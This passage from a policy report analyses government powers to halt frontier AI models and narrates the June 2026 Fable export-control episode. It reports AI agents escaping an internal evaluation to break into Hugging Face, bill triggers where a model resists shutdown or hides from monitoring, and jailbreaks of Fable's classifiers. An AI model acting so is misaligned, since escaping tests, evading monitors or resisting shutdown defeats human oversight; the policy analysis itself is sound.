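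Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States also counts as exporting it to that person's country. The rule exempts permanent residents and refugees, but not engineers on work visas.

These features explain how a foreign trade law could keep Anthropic's models from the American public in June 2026. The directive covered foreign nationals at home and abroad, including Anthropic's own employees, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. The law firm calls the directive the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model. Anthropic shut off access for every customer without trying to sort them by nationality. Sorting would have been difficult because many requests reach a model through other companies' software, which may not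 record who sent them.

Export controls can therefore stop deployment, in practice for everybody, but they do not directly restrict development. An American company needs no export licence to train a model in Texas with a team of citizens and permanent residents. However, frontier developers employ many foreign researchers, and a directive that bars them from accessing a model also bars them from improving it. The Commerce Department could slow a project considerably this way, even if the directive did not mention training. The delay would depend on who was on the team, and the company could reduce it by reorganising.

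It is disputed whether answering a question on a website is an export at all. Someone who uses a hosted model receives text, while the weights stay on the company's servers. In guidance going back to 2009, the bureau told cloud providers that letting customers use computing power remotely was not in itself subject to the export rules. But some answers could contain controlled technology, such as detailed help in building a weapon, and giving those to a foreign national looks much more like an export. The Biden administration tried to settle part of the matter in January 2025 by adding the weights of the most advanced closed models to the control list, but the Trump administration announced that May that it would rescind the rule. Published technology falls outside the rules, so a letter poses much less risk to a developer that releases its weights openly.

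A company has few legal grounds for fighting such a letter. The 2018 law exempts these decisions from the ordinary court review of agency actions, so the company is left to argue that the department exceeded the statute or violated the Constitution. The obvious constitutional argument is free speech. A federal appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects source code, but courts have not settled whether it protects a model's answers. Wilful violations carry up to 20 years in prison, so few executives would want to test the law by ignoring the letter.

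### The Defense Production Act and emergency powers

Congress passed the Defense Production Act of 1950 to make companies produce things. Under the Act, the President can require a firm to accept government contracts and put them ahead of other work, and can allocate materials, services and facilities for national defence. This makes the Act far better suited to ordering a company to build a model for the Pentagon than to ordering it to halt development.

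A government lawyer seeking a halt would rely on the Act's allocation power. If the President assigned a data centre's chips to military work for 90 days, commercial training there would stop. However, the Act restricts the use of this power over the civilian market to materials that are scarce and essential to national defence, and a judge might object to an allocation really meant to leave the chips idle. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize steel mills during the Korean War, although he argued that the war effort needed them, because Congress had not given him that power. So the Act probably can't be used to stop deployment or development.

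The Defense Production Act is more useful for gathering information. President Biden used it in an October 2023 executive order that required developers to report very large training runs and the results of safety tests. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Another provision, section 708, lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements between companies and gives the participants a defence against antitrust claims. It might already provide the waiver that Amodei has asked for. The agreement would have to serve national defence, and the Attorney General would have to find that no less anticompetitive arrangement would achieve the same purpose. It is unclear whether a pact to build less would qualify.

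The other candidate is the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, the legal basis for most American sanctions. The President must first declare an emergency over a threat that comes wholly or largely from abroad. He can then block transactions and regulate property in which foreigners have an interest. These powers would clearly let him stop a developer from serving customers in a named country.

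It is doubtful that the president could use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act to stop training inside the United States. The government could argue that foreign shareholders, such as Japan's SoftBank at OpenAI, supply the foreign interest the Act requires, and courts have read that phrase broadly. But the threat must also come from abroad. Theft of a model's weights by a foreign intelligence service would meet that condition more easily than an American model escaping its developer's control. The Act also exempts "informational materials", and in 2020 federal judges relied partly on that exemption when they blocked Trump's first attempt to ban TikTok. In February 2026 the Supreme Court held that the Act does not authorise tariffs, which suggests that the justices would be reluctant to read its general wording as granting power over AI training.

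The June 2026 directive showed that the government can do more about released models than many people assumed, but Villasenor's finding that nobody has clear authority to halt training still looks right.

### The EU AI Act

EU law gives regulators a more direct power. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces these duties and has had its main powers to do so since 2 August 2026.

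The Commission can first demand documents and information. If these are not enough, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself and require the provider to give it access. Article 93 then allows it to ask a provider to do any of the following:

- comply with its duties under the Act;
- reduce a risk, where the evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk at EU level;
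- restrict the model's availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it.

The requirement of serious and substantiated concern applies only to the second measure. The Commission needs to show only that taking a model off the market is "necessary and appropriate". A company would surely argue in court that the harsher measure must require at least as much evidence as the milder one.

The Act calls these measures requests, but a provider that ignores one can be fined up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so they count as orders under the definitions used here. A company's promise to obey orders but not requests would therefore still cover them.

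Article 93 also lets the Commission make a voluntary commitment legally binding. Before requesting a measure, the Commission can open a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider of a systemic-risk model offers commitments to reduce the risk during that dialogue, the Commission can make them binding by formal decision and declare that it has no further grounds for action. A company could offer a halt promise this way, for example to suspend EU access within a day of a written demand. Posting the promise on X would not be enough, because the commitment has to be offered in the dialogue and address a systemic risk in the EU.

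The AI Act is unclear about the penalty for breaking a binding commitment. EU antitrust law expressly allows fines for this, but the AI Act's list of punishable conduct does not mention it. The list does include ignoring a requested measure and infringing the Act's provisions, so the Commission could argue that the breach counts as an infringement, or reopen the case and request the measure it had set aside. The courts have not yet ruled on either approach.

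The EU AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a provider places a model on the EU market, and a company that left that market could keep training elsewhere. However, providers of systemic-risk models must assess risks that arise from development, and the Commission believes their duties cover a model's whole life from the start of its main training run. On that view, the Commission might require a pause in further training to reduce risk in a model already on the market. It would have a much harder time stopping the first training run of a model that its provider had not yet offered in the EU.

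The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act, goes further on paper. Companies that sign its safety chapter promise to continue developing a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. As under the Seoul pledge, the company makes that judgement, but under the code a regulator can ask to see its reasoning. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

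### China's approval rules

Under interim measures in force since August 2023, China requires companies that offer the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion to pass a security assessment and file their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator. In practice, a company registers its model and waits for approval before a public launch. Regulators can order a provider that breaks the rules to suspend its service if it refuses to correct the problem or the case is serious.

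The measures exempt companies and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. Like the European rules, they cover deployment but not development. This legal gap probably matters less than it does in the United States, because a Chinese developer that refused an informal instruction to stop training would still need the same regulator's approval for its next product, and so might not feel free to refuse.

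### What a halt promise adds

A promise to withdraw a deployed model on demand adds little to federal power in the United States, because Commerce can often get the same result within hours by sending an export directive. The promise saves more time in Europe, where the Commission will normally have to gather information and evaluate the model first, and in California, where Bonta sued over an attack four months after it happened.

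A promise could also remove the delay caused by litigation, which would help most where the government's authority is weak. A developer that received an allocation order under the Defense Production Act would have a good chance of persuading a judge to suspend it, and training would continue during the litigation. If the company had promised to stop first and sue afterwards, the government would get its halt and the court could still decide whether it was lawful. A promise never to sue would be harder to defend, since a judge is the main protection against an official who demands a halt to punish a company or help its rival.

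The biggest gap in the government's powers concerns training. No American statute would clearly require a developer to stop training a model if the Commerce Secretary sent a letter demanding it, so the Secretary would rely mainly on the company's promise to halt. That promise would also let the government obtain by letter what Congress has never authorised, without the findings, deadlines and appeals that a statute would normally require. A careful company would therefore want some of those conditions in its promise.

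Existing law offers a few ways to make such a promise enforceable. The company could put it in its SB 53 framework, though the fine for breaking it would be small and the 30-day loophole would remain. A more demanding route is for a federal agency that buys the company's AI models to make a halt clause one of the terms of purchase. The company would then have received something in return for its promise, so the government could sue for breach like any other customer.

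## Would licensing or a shutdown law replace the promise?

A halt promise matters because the law currently lets a developer carry on until someone stops it. If training a model required a licence, a company could not start until a public authority approved it, even if no official had noticed a danger, found a legal power and demanded a halt.

Licensing also shifts the burden of proof from the government to the company. Officials who order a halt must justify it, and training continues while they build their case. A company that applies for a licence must instead show that its plans are safe enough, and it loses money for every week it waits for a decision. Medicines regulation already works this way. The drawback is that a slow or timid authority holds up harmless models, though without licensing the same authority would let dangerous ones through.

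Legislators can also choose a blocking power, which lets companies proceed unless officials object. People easily confuse it with licensing because both can keep a model off the market, but a blocking power does so only if officials act.

Licensing would make a promise to halt training largely unnecessary only if developers needed a licence to train. If they needed one only to release a model, they could still train it and use it internally.

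### What the companies have asked for

On 16 May 2023 Altman told a Senate subcommittee that he would create "a new agency that licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take licences away. "Any effort" is broad enough to include training, so this was a bigger concession than anything OpenAI has offered since. Congress did not take up the proposal. A later bill would have created an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office to oversee frontier models, advanced chips and rented computing power, but it did not become law either.

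By June 2026, Altman was advising against requiring government approval before a model's release. That advice is in some tension with OpenAI's argument that month that elected governments should set the pace of AI development, although a government could set general rules without approving each model. The White House shares his view on approvals. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing before companies release new models.

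Anthropic moved towards more government control. Alongside Amodei's June 2026 essay, the company proposed that frontier developers must test their models, publish the results, hire at least one independent evaluator and protect their systems against theft. The government could then "block or deter" the release of a model that posed a significant risk of catastrophe. Fines would depend on a company's worldwide revenue and rise with repeated violations. Developers that earned less than $500 million from AI would still be covered if they spent more than $1 billion on AI research.

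The proposal is for mandatory testing with a blocking power, which is weaker than licensing. Amodei's comparison with aircraft, which need approval before they fly, suggests something stricter. But the word "deter" leaves room for a much milder law, in which the government fines a company after a dangerous release and the model stays on sale. Anthropic suggested lawmakers could start with a lighter approach and tighten it later. Amodei asked in November for a power over training, but the proposal was still not licensing, because regulators would have to step in under set conditions.

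### The AI Kill Switch Act

On 23 July 2026 Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917) in the U.S. Congress. According to Anadolu Agency, the bill would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their own models and to use it when the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) ordered them to. Officials would not be able to shut the models down themselves.

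The bill covers AI systems developed with computing power that would cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices. It applies to companies that run such a system, offer it to others through a hosted or similar service, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. DHS would revise these definitions within 90 days of enactment and then every year. Personal, academic and other non-commercial uses are exempt.

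The revenue test counts the previous year's revenue "from such technology". If a court applied it to each model separately, a model released this spring would have no revenue to count, so the newest and most capable models would escape the law until their second year. The drafters probably meant the combined revenue from all of a company's large models, and DHS could make that clear in its rules.

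Covered companies would have to be able to stop a model from answering requests, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts and shut the model down. DHS would also consider requiring gentler tools, such as slowing a model, disabling one of its abilities or moving customers to an earlier version. An emergency order would then work as follows:

1. DHS, acting through its cybersecurity agency, determines that a "covered incident" has occurred. A model may have interfered with a lawful instruction to shut it down, hidden what it can do or is doing from a monitoring system, or done something unintended that killed at least 10 people or caused $100 million in damage. The last kind of incident is a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.
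2. After consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, DHS orders the company to take action in proportion to the incident.
3. The company carries out the order "as soon as practicable", preserves the model's weights and operating records, warns users and confirms that it has complied.
4. DHS checks, through audits, on-site inspections or other forensic work, and reports to Congress.
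5. The company has 48 hours to ask DHS to reconsider, but must obey in the meantime. DHS has five days to answer, and silence counts as a refusal. The company can also go to the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. within 60 days.
6. A company that breaks the general rules faces a fine of up to $2 million a day. For breaking the emergency provisions, the maximum is $20 million a day.

The fourth step would let officials inspect a company themselves, which almost no halt promise allows. But the bill sets no limit on how long an order lasts and does not require DHS to state what would end it. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in about $137 million a day, so it could pay the $20 million daily fine and keep most of its revenue. The Attorney General could also ask a judge to enforce the order, which would be harder to ignore than the fine.

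The bill's main limit is the condition in the first step, which lets DHS issue an order only after an incident. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, describes a broader power over any AI system "that can cause catastrophic harm". If officials had strong evidence that a model was dangerous but no incident had occurred, they could only ask the company to withdraw it, and the outcome would depend on the company's promise.

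### Would the Act have covered the Hugging Face breach?

Two days before Lieu and Moran introduced their bill, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Anadolu Agency called this the "immediate catalyst" for the bill. The draft on Lieu's website is dated 13 July, eight days before the disclosure, so the disclosure may explain the attention the bill received but not its wording. The earlier drafting date may also be why the text fits the breach poorly.

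OpenAI is the kind of company the Act covers, since it sells access to large models and earns far more than $500 million. According to Anadolu Agency, the attack involved two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more advanced one that OpenAI was still testing. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes the bill as covering only systems that companies offer to third parties, which would exclude the unreleased model. The text is less clear, because it defines covered technology only by the cost of computing and mentions outside customers in its definition of a covered company. DHS could therefore argue that OpenAI's public products bring the whole company under the Act, including its unreleased models. OpenAI would reply that the Act is about technology the company has made available.

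The exemption for testing is a bigger obstacle. A covered incident has to happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses. OpenAI said the breach happened during an "internal evaluation" that prompts models to attempt advanced attacks, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

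DHS could reasonably argue that the exemption ended when the agents got out, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing "in a controlled environment" and agents that have broken into another company's systems are no longer in one. But the bill also exempts "other structured testing" without defining it, so OpenAI could say that its evaluation was still a structured test even after the controls failed. Anadolu Agency concluded that the breach would not necessarily have triggered the law.

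Even if DHS overcame that obstacle, it would still have to identify a trigger. The models were pursuing a narrow objective that OpenAI had set, by means it had not foreseen. The bill's loss-of-control clause refers to an unintended *goal*, so OpenAI could argue that it had intended the goal and only the method was wrong. DHS would do better to look for evidence that the agents had evaded monitoring or changed their own restrictions, both of which the bill lists.

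If DHS won all these arguments, it could order OpenAI to stop running the models, which would end an attack in progress. But it probably could not order OpenAI to stop training the next one. Every action the bill specifically requires companies to be able to take concerns a finished model or its users. An order "may include" those actions, which leaves room for others, but a court would probably hesitate to add a training ban. The bill would not cover a developer that trained an enormous model and sold nothing.

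Congress could fix much of this by deleting the exemption for tests that affect outside systems, covering models in internal use, and adding training runs to the list of things DHS can stop. Without those changes, the Kill Switch Act would replace a promise to withdraw a product after an incident but would do little to replace a promise to halt development.

### Bills that would cover training

Two other bills go further. On the same day in July, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the U.S. Congress, which would let the Commerce Secretary order temporary halts. In September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would pause development by law, without an official having to demand it. The Standard describes that bill in detail.

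| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bill number | H.R. 9917 | H.R. 9925 | H.R. 10538 and S. 5493 |
| Who imposes the halt | Homeland Security Secretary | Commerce Secretary | Congress, in the statute itself |
| Grounds | A covered incident has happened | A model presents an imminent catastrophic risk | The model used at least 10^25 operations in training |
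| What stops | Mainly the running and sale of a model | Development, deployment or internal use of a named model | Training, modification and first release |
| How long | No limit stated | 45 days at first, then 90 days at a time | Until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has made its rules |
| Maximum penalties | $20 million a day | $10 million a day; 10 years in prison for wilful breaches | 20 years in prison for some reckless breaches; a 10-year ban from the industry for others |

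### How the FRONTIER Act would work

The FRONTIER Act's emergency powers apply to any developer that has trained, or started training, a model using more than 10^26 operations, whether or not the developer has customers. The act's definition of catastrophic risk is close to the one in California's SB 53 and uses the same thresholds.

The Commerce Secretary could impose restrictions based on a preliminary view of the danger. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the risk was too urgent. The developer could then demand a hearing, at which the Commerce Department would have to show that "adequate evidence" supports the order. To keep the restrictions in place beyond the first 45 days, the Secretary would have to make a written finding, and a new one based on current facts for every renewal.

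Each order would also have to state the conditions for lifting it. A rule like this would have been useful to Anthropic in June 2026, when the government allegedly set a condition for Fable's return that the company could not meet without ruining the model. The rule would not completely solve that problem, because the Secretary could issue an order even when no corrective action is available, but the order would expire unless the Secretary could justify it again.

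An order would also cover later versions of the model, including new models trained in substantial part on its outputs, so a company could not avoid the order by retraining the model slightly and renaming it.

This Act would clearly cover the unreleased model in the Hugging Face breach, because the Secretary could restrict internal use. The Secretary would also have to find that OpenAI's continued testing posed an imminent risk of an incident as large as the definition requires, and that size would be hard to establish. An official could reasonably point to agents that had already escaped one test, but OpenAI would say that a break-in at one company falls far short of $1 billion in damage.

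Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary could turn the letter asking developers to suspend large training runs for 90 days into binding orders, one for each developer, with findings to support them. The Act would also make such orders the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. If officials tried another way, their action would be unenforceable and the company could sue.

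That clause would change what a halt promise means. A company that received a letter without a finding could say it had promised to respect the government, and that Congress had told the government to use an order. It could still agree, but refusing would look much less like defiance. For the gravest dangers, the FRONTIER Act would replace most of the promise with something better, because officials would have to give reasons and the halt would have an end.

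The promise would still matter for risks that are serious but not imminent. Officials could also keep using other laws for other purposes, such as stopping a foreign government from getting a model, as long as the danger of imminent catastrophe was not a substantial part of the reason.

The Act would also strengthen written promises by requiring large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office (2026) puts the penalty for a violation at up to $1 million a day. A developer that broke a halt promise in its framework could therefore face a daily federal penalty, which improves on the single fine under SB 53. But the 30-day loophole in the California law would remain.

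The FRONTIER Act would license inspectors rather than developers. The largest developers would have to hire a government-licensed "independent verification organisation" and give it continuing access to their records. An organisation that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. This would make it harder for an administration to claim ignorance, though the Secretary could still do nothing.

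The system would also need staff. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the LessWrong forum, lists the jobs that would fall to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, including licensing the verifiers and reviewing incident reports. The bill provides for this official in its list of definitions. If the office were understaffed, the Secretary could be making emergency decisions about the most advanced models with little expert help.

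Under the FRONTIER Act, courts would review an order to block a model after the government issued it. Senators have discussed an alternative that would require a court's approval first. This would protect companies better against an official with a grudge, but judges would need technical advice and the government would lose time. An emergency exception could shorten the delay, but officials would have to avoid using it routinely.

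### The ban on superintelligence

Sanders's bill comes closest to licensing because it would bar everyone from training an advanced model by default. Unlike under a licensing system, though, no company could win permission during the pause by showing that its model was safe. The end of the pause would depend on the government hiring staff and writing rules. An administration that wanted the pause over would have good reason to do this quickly, while neglecting the new department would prolong it.

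The permanent ban on superintelligence would remain after the pause, and its definition of superintelligence would cause problems. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the criteria include the ability to speed up AI research and the ability to get into secured systems without authorisation. If meeting any one criterion were enough, some of today's models might already qualify and be banned, since OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face. If a model had to meet all of them, developers would argue for years over whether theirs did.

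A halt promise would add little under this bill while the pause lasted. Companies would have to obey a law that carries prison terms, so their opinion of government authority would hardly matter.

### Prospects in Congress

None of these bills had become law by early December 2026. Lieu's was in the House Homeland Security Committee. By 19 October it had 12 cosponsors, two of them Republicans, according to *AI Kill Switch Act*, by the legislation tracker PRIA. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends on 3 January 2027. If it doesn't, he will have to reintroduce the bill, though from a stronger position, because House Democrats have elected him chair of their caucus.

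The FRONTIER Act had 11 cosponsors from both parties in November, but Trahan and Obernolte, who wrote it, may be splitting over how far it should limit state laws. As introduced, it would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Trahan's office says this is aimed at laws like SB 53. On 19 November Trahan published an outline of changes that would let states keep stricter laws, but the full text had not been released ten days later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), citing Politico, reports that Obernolte had not signed on to the changes and that Trahan may go ahead without him.

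Democrats will control both chambers from January, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. They will still face President Trump, who has encouraged companies to police themselves. If he vetoed a bill, overriding him would take two thirds of each chamber, which would require up to 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate if every member voted.

Public opinion may help the three proposals. In a September poll, 64 percent of Americans said that AI was developing "too fast", according to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). But the same article reported no clear consensus in Congress on what a final law should include. The Kill Switch Act probably has the best chance of passing, because it requires the least of companies and has some appeal to both parties. A ban on superintelligence has almost no chance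 while Trump is president. Companies' promises will therefore probably have to substitute for a law for at least another year.

### Objections and replies

Critics of licensing worry about regulatory capture, the accusation that Sacks made against Altman and Amodei in September. A company that already has lawyers, test results and contacts at the agency can get a licence more easily than a newcomer. Supporters reply that the rules would apply only to companies with huge models. That protects small firms, but not a challenger that has just raised enough money to train its first frontier model, the rival that incumbents have most reason to fear. The objection is much weaker against a shutdown power, which places very little burden on a newcomer unless it receives an order.

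Companies might also capture the verifiers. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer would choose and hire its own verifier, so verifiers could compete by being lenient. The bill includes conflict-of-interest rules to prevent this, and a verifier could lose its licence if models it had approved turned out to be unsafe. Both safeguards are sensible, though the second might take effect only after something had gone badly wrong.

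Much of the industry's lobbying concerns which government makes the rules. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, wants one national standard. It estimates that overriding state laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, though Broadband Breakfast notes that this figure rests on the group's own assumptions. A weak federal law that cancelled stronger state ones would be a victory for the companies. Anthropic says Congress should override state laws only with a federal law at least as strong as the one Anthropic proposes. Lieu has also said he would reject a bill that stops states from exceeding federal standards.

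The danger of political abuse is more serious. An official with the power to halt a model could use it to punish a company for criticising the government, or to help a competitor. The Kill Switch Act would be easier to abuse in this way than the FRONTIER Act. AI models often do things their developers did not intend, so an official could describe many ordinary failures as a model pursuing an unintended goal. DHS would also hear the first appeal against its own order. The order has to be proportionate, and the appeals court could set it aside, but the bill does not require the court to expedite its review.

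The FRONTIER Act has better protections, but a court could suspend a provisional order only on constitutional grounds until the Secretary issued a final one. A company could lose up to 45 days that way, long enough for a competitor to launch first. The Secretary must consult the Under Secretary for AI Security but does not need that official's agreement.

Defenders of these bills can answer that the government already has such power in a worse form, through the Commerce Department's export letters, and that a law requiring evidence, deadlines and reports to Congress would leave less room for abuse. I see no flaw in that reply for the FRONTIER Act, because it would close off other routes to a halt on the same grounds. The reply does not work for the Kill Switch Act, which would add a new power and leave the old ones in place.

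A government that wanted faster AI development could also abuse its emergency powers by never using them, since all of them are discretionary. Licensing would protect the public better against an inattentive government, because nothing could proceed without a decision. But it wouldn't protect anyone against a government determined to help the companies, because officials could approve every application.

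A shutdown law might make people feel safer than they are. It works only on models the company still controls, so it would do little about stolen weights. It also depends on someone noticing the problem. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which supports compulsory audits, told the Associated Press that "it's harder to conduct oversight" as models become more powerful.

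Every halt promise assumes that the company can shut its system down. Brendan Steinhauser, a supporter of the Kill Switch Act at the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, told Roll Call that no law guarantees companies can do this when a system escapes human control. A legal duty to build and maintain that ability would be worth having even if DHS never issued an order. But it would not make testing safer, because a company could meet every requirement of the Act and still run the evaluation that OpenAI ran in July.

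## What happened when the US government intervened in June 2026?

In June 2026, before those three bills were introduced, the US government moved to limit access to the newest models from two companies within two weeks. It ordered Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and it asked OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 only to approved partners at first. Neither company had promised to halt development if a government demanded it, but the two cases are the best evidence so far of what a frontier developer does when officials tell it to hold back a model.

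### The executive order of 2 June

Ten days before the order to Anthropic, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). It gave federal agencies 60 days to build a classified test of how well AI models can attack computer systems, which the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would use to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Agencies had the same 60 days to design a voluntary framework for vetting those models. A participating developer could give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and could choose those partners together with officials.

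A May draft had allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials had lobbied for 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, so the public could wait longer. News reports often wrongly describe them as a wait before public release.

The order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing, but it preserves every power that agencies already hold under other laws. The Commerce Department could therefore still use export controls, and it did so before the voluntary framework existed.

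### Anthropic, 9 to 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. They share one underlying model, which the company considers better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled people. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went to a small group of partners for defensive work, under a programme called Project Glasswing. Fable 5 went to the general public with classifiers, smaller AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company deliberately set these to block many harmless requests as well, and warned at launch that making any model fully jailbreak-proof is probably impossible.

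Trust between Anthropic and Washington was already low. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the administration had approved 111 organisations for access to Mythos, and that Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. One of the additions was a South Korean telecoms firm that officials suspected of links to China. A source close to Anthropic said that the government had asked the company some weeks earlier to cut off a telecoms firm, apparently the same one, and that Anthropic quickly did so. The NSA was reportedly pushing for emergency export controls before Fable came out.

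On Thursday 11 June Andy Jassy, chief executive of Amazon, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that Amazon's researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors. Sources familiar with Amazon told Herrera and Nolan that the subject came up by chance, on a call about something else. Cai and Haslett (2026), in *The whirlwind 24 hours that led to export controls on Anthropic*, quote a person saying that Amazon was answering a request for feedback. At least five other companies contacted officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

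Senior officials met on Friday morning and then tried to reach Amodei. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", which it did not explain. Amodei spoke to officials three times that day. He argued that the bypass was narrow and posed less risk than a jailbreak that removed all safeguards. They urged him to withdraw the model voluntarily. He asked for more time and information but made no commitment, and Bessent told him he was making a "bad decision", according to *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026).

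Commerce Secretary Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. It required Anthropic, "until further notice", to get a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model, and it threatened criminal and civil penalties. Lutnick cited laws meant to keep civilian technology from the intelligence services of hostile militaries, but he did not explain why these models needed controls, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

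Anthropic could not check the nationality of its users as they logged in, so it switched both models off for every customer. Fable was offline by about 10 p.m., less than five hours after the letter. Anthropic's older models stayed available.

Accounts conflict on whether Amodei refused a government request. David Sacks, who was advising Trump at the time, wrote the next day that officials had asked Amodei to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, that he had declined, and that the administration had then acted "reluctantly" (Tom's Hardware, *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak*). A source close to Anthropic replied that the company had received no details and had never refused to fix anything (Fox Business, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

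By both accounts, Fable was still on sale when the 90 minutes ran out. Asking for more time was a reasonable response to a deadline that came without evidence. But Anthropic could have switched Fable off for the weekend, studied the complaint and argued afterwards. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that if the company had fixed the problem or paused access, "this would have never happened". The source had an interest in saying so, and Anthropic had no assurance that officials would let the model return on Monday. Even so, a pause of a few days would have been much less damaging than what followed.

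Amodei's conduct was consistent with the essay he published the same week, in which he asked for the government to have a legal power to block dangerous releases, with protections against arbitrary use. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic repeated that government should be able to block unsafe models through a process "grounded in technical facts". It complied with the directive, although it said the action did not meet that standard.

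### Anthropic, 13 to 30 June

Anthropic's main objection was that the government had recalled a product used by hundreds of millions of people because of a minor flaw. The Amazon researchers had got Fable to identify some software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. Anthropic later gave the same tasks to other models. Several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and all of the models it tried, at least eight, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic argued that if the government applied this standard across the industry, no frontier developer could release anything new.

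Anthropic ran those tests itself, but outsiders broadly agreed with the company. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and had seen the Amazon report, told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions that software defenders ask every day. More than 120 security and technology professionals asked the government to lift the controls, in an open letter described in PYMNTS's *Cybersecurity Experts Ask Feds to Lift Restrictions on Mythos*.

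Some evidence also supported the government. Xander Davies leads the team at the UK's AI Security Institute that tests models by attacking them. On the day of the launch, he wrote that his team had built a jailbreak "within a few hours of access" and later extended it to some multi-step tasks, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026). Officials also believed that no other company's model matched Mythos. They seem to have worried less about what Amazon's trick had produced than about what a better one might get out of the same model.

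The administration may have had another worry. Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reported that it feared an organisation tied to China had used Mythos. A better classifier on Fable would not address that. Because Lutnick's letter gave no reason, Anthropic had to work out from phone calls and press reports which problem to solve.

Anthropic's engineers were in Washington by Sunday 14 June and met Commerce officials the next day, but by Tuesday the talks had ended without a deal. On 18 June four members of the House wrote to Lutnick (U.S. House of Representatives, *Letter to Commerce Department on frontier model export controls*, 2026) to ask whether the department had first asked Anthropic to pause voluntarily, what evidence it had, whether other models could do the same things, and what would end the restriction. Two of the four,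 Obernolte and Lieu, introduced competing bills the next month.

Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, testified to a House committee in July. According to S&P Global (2026), he denied that a phone call had prompted the letter and said that the department had evaluated the risks of spreading the model. He also confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the decision, because letters of this kind do not need their approval. Commerce had therefore been able to remove the model from the world market in an afternoon on its own authority.

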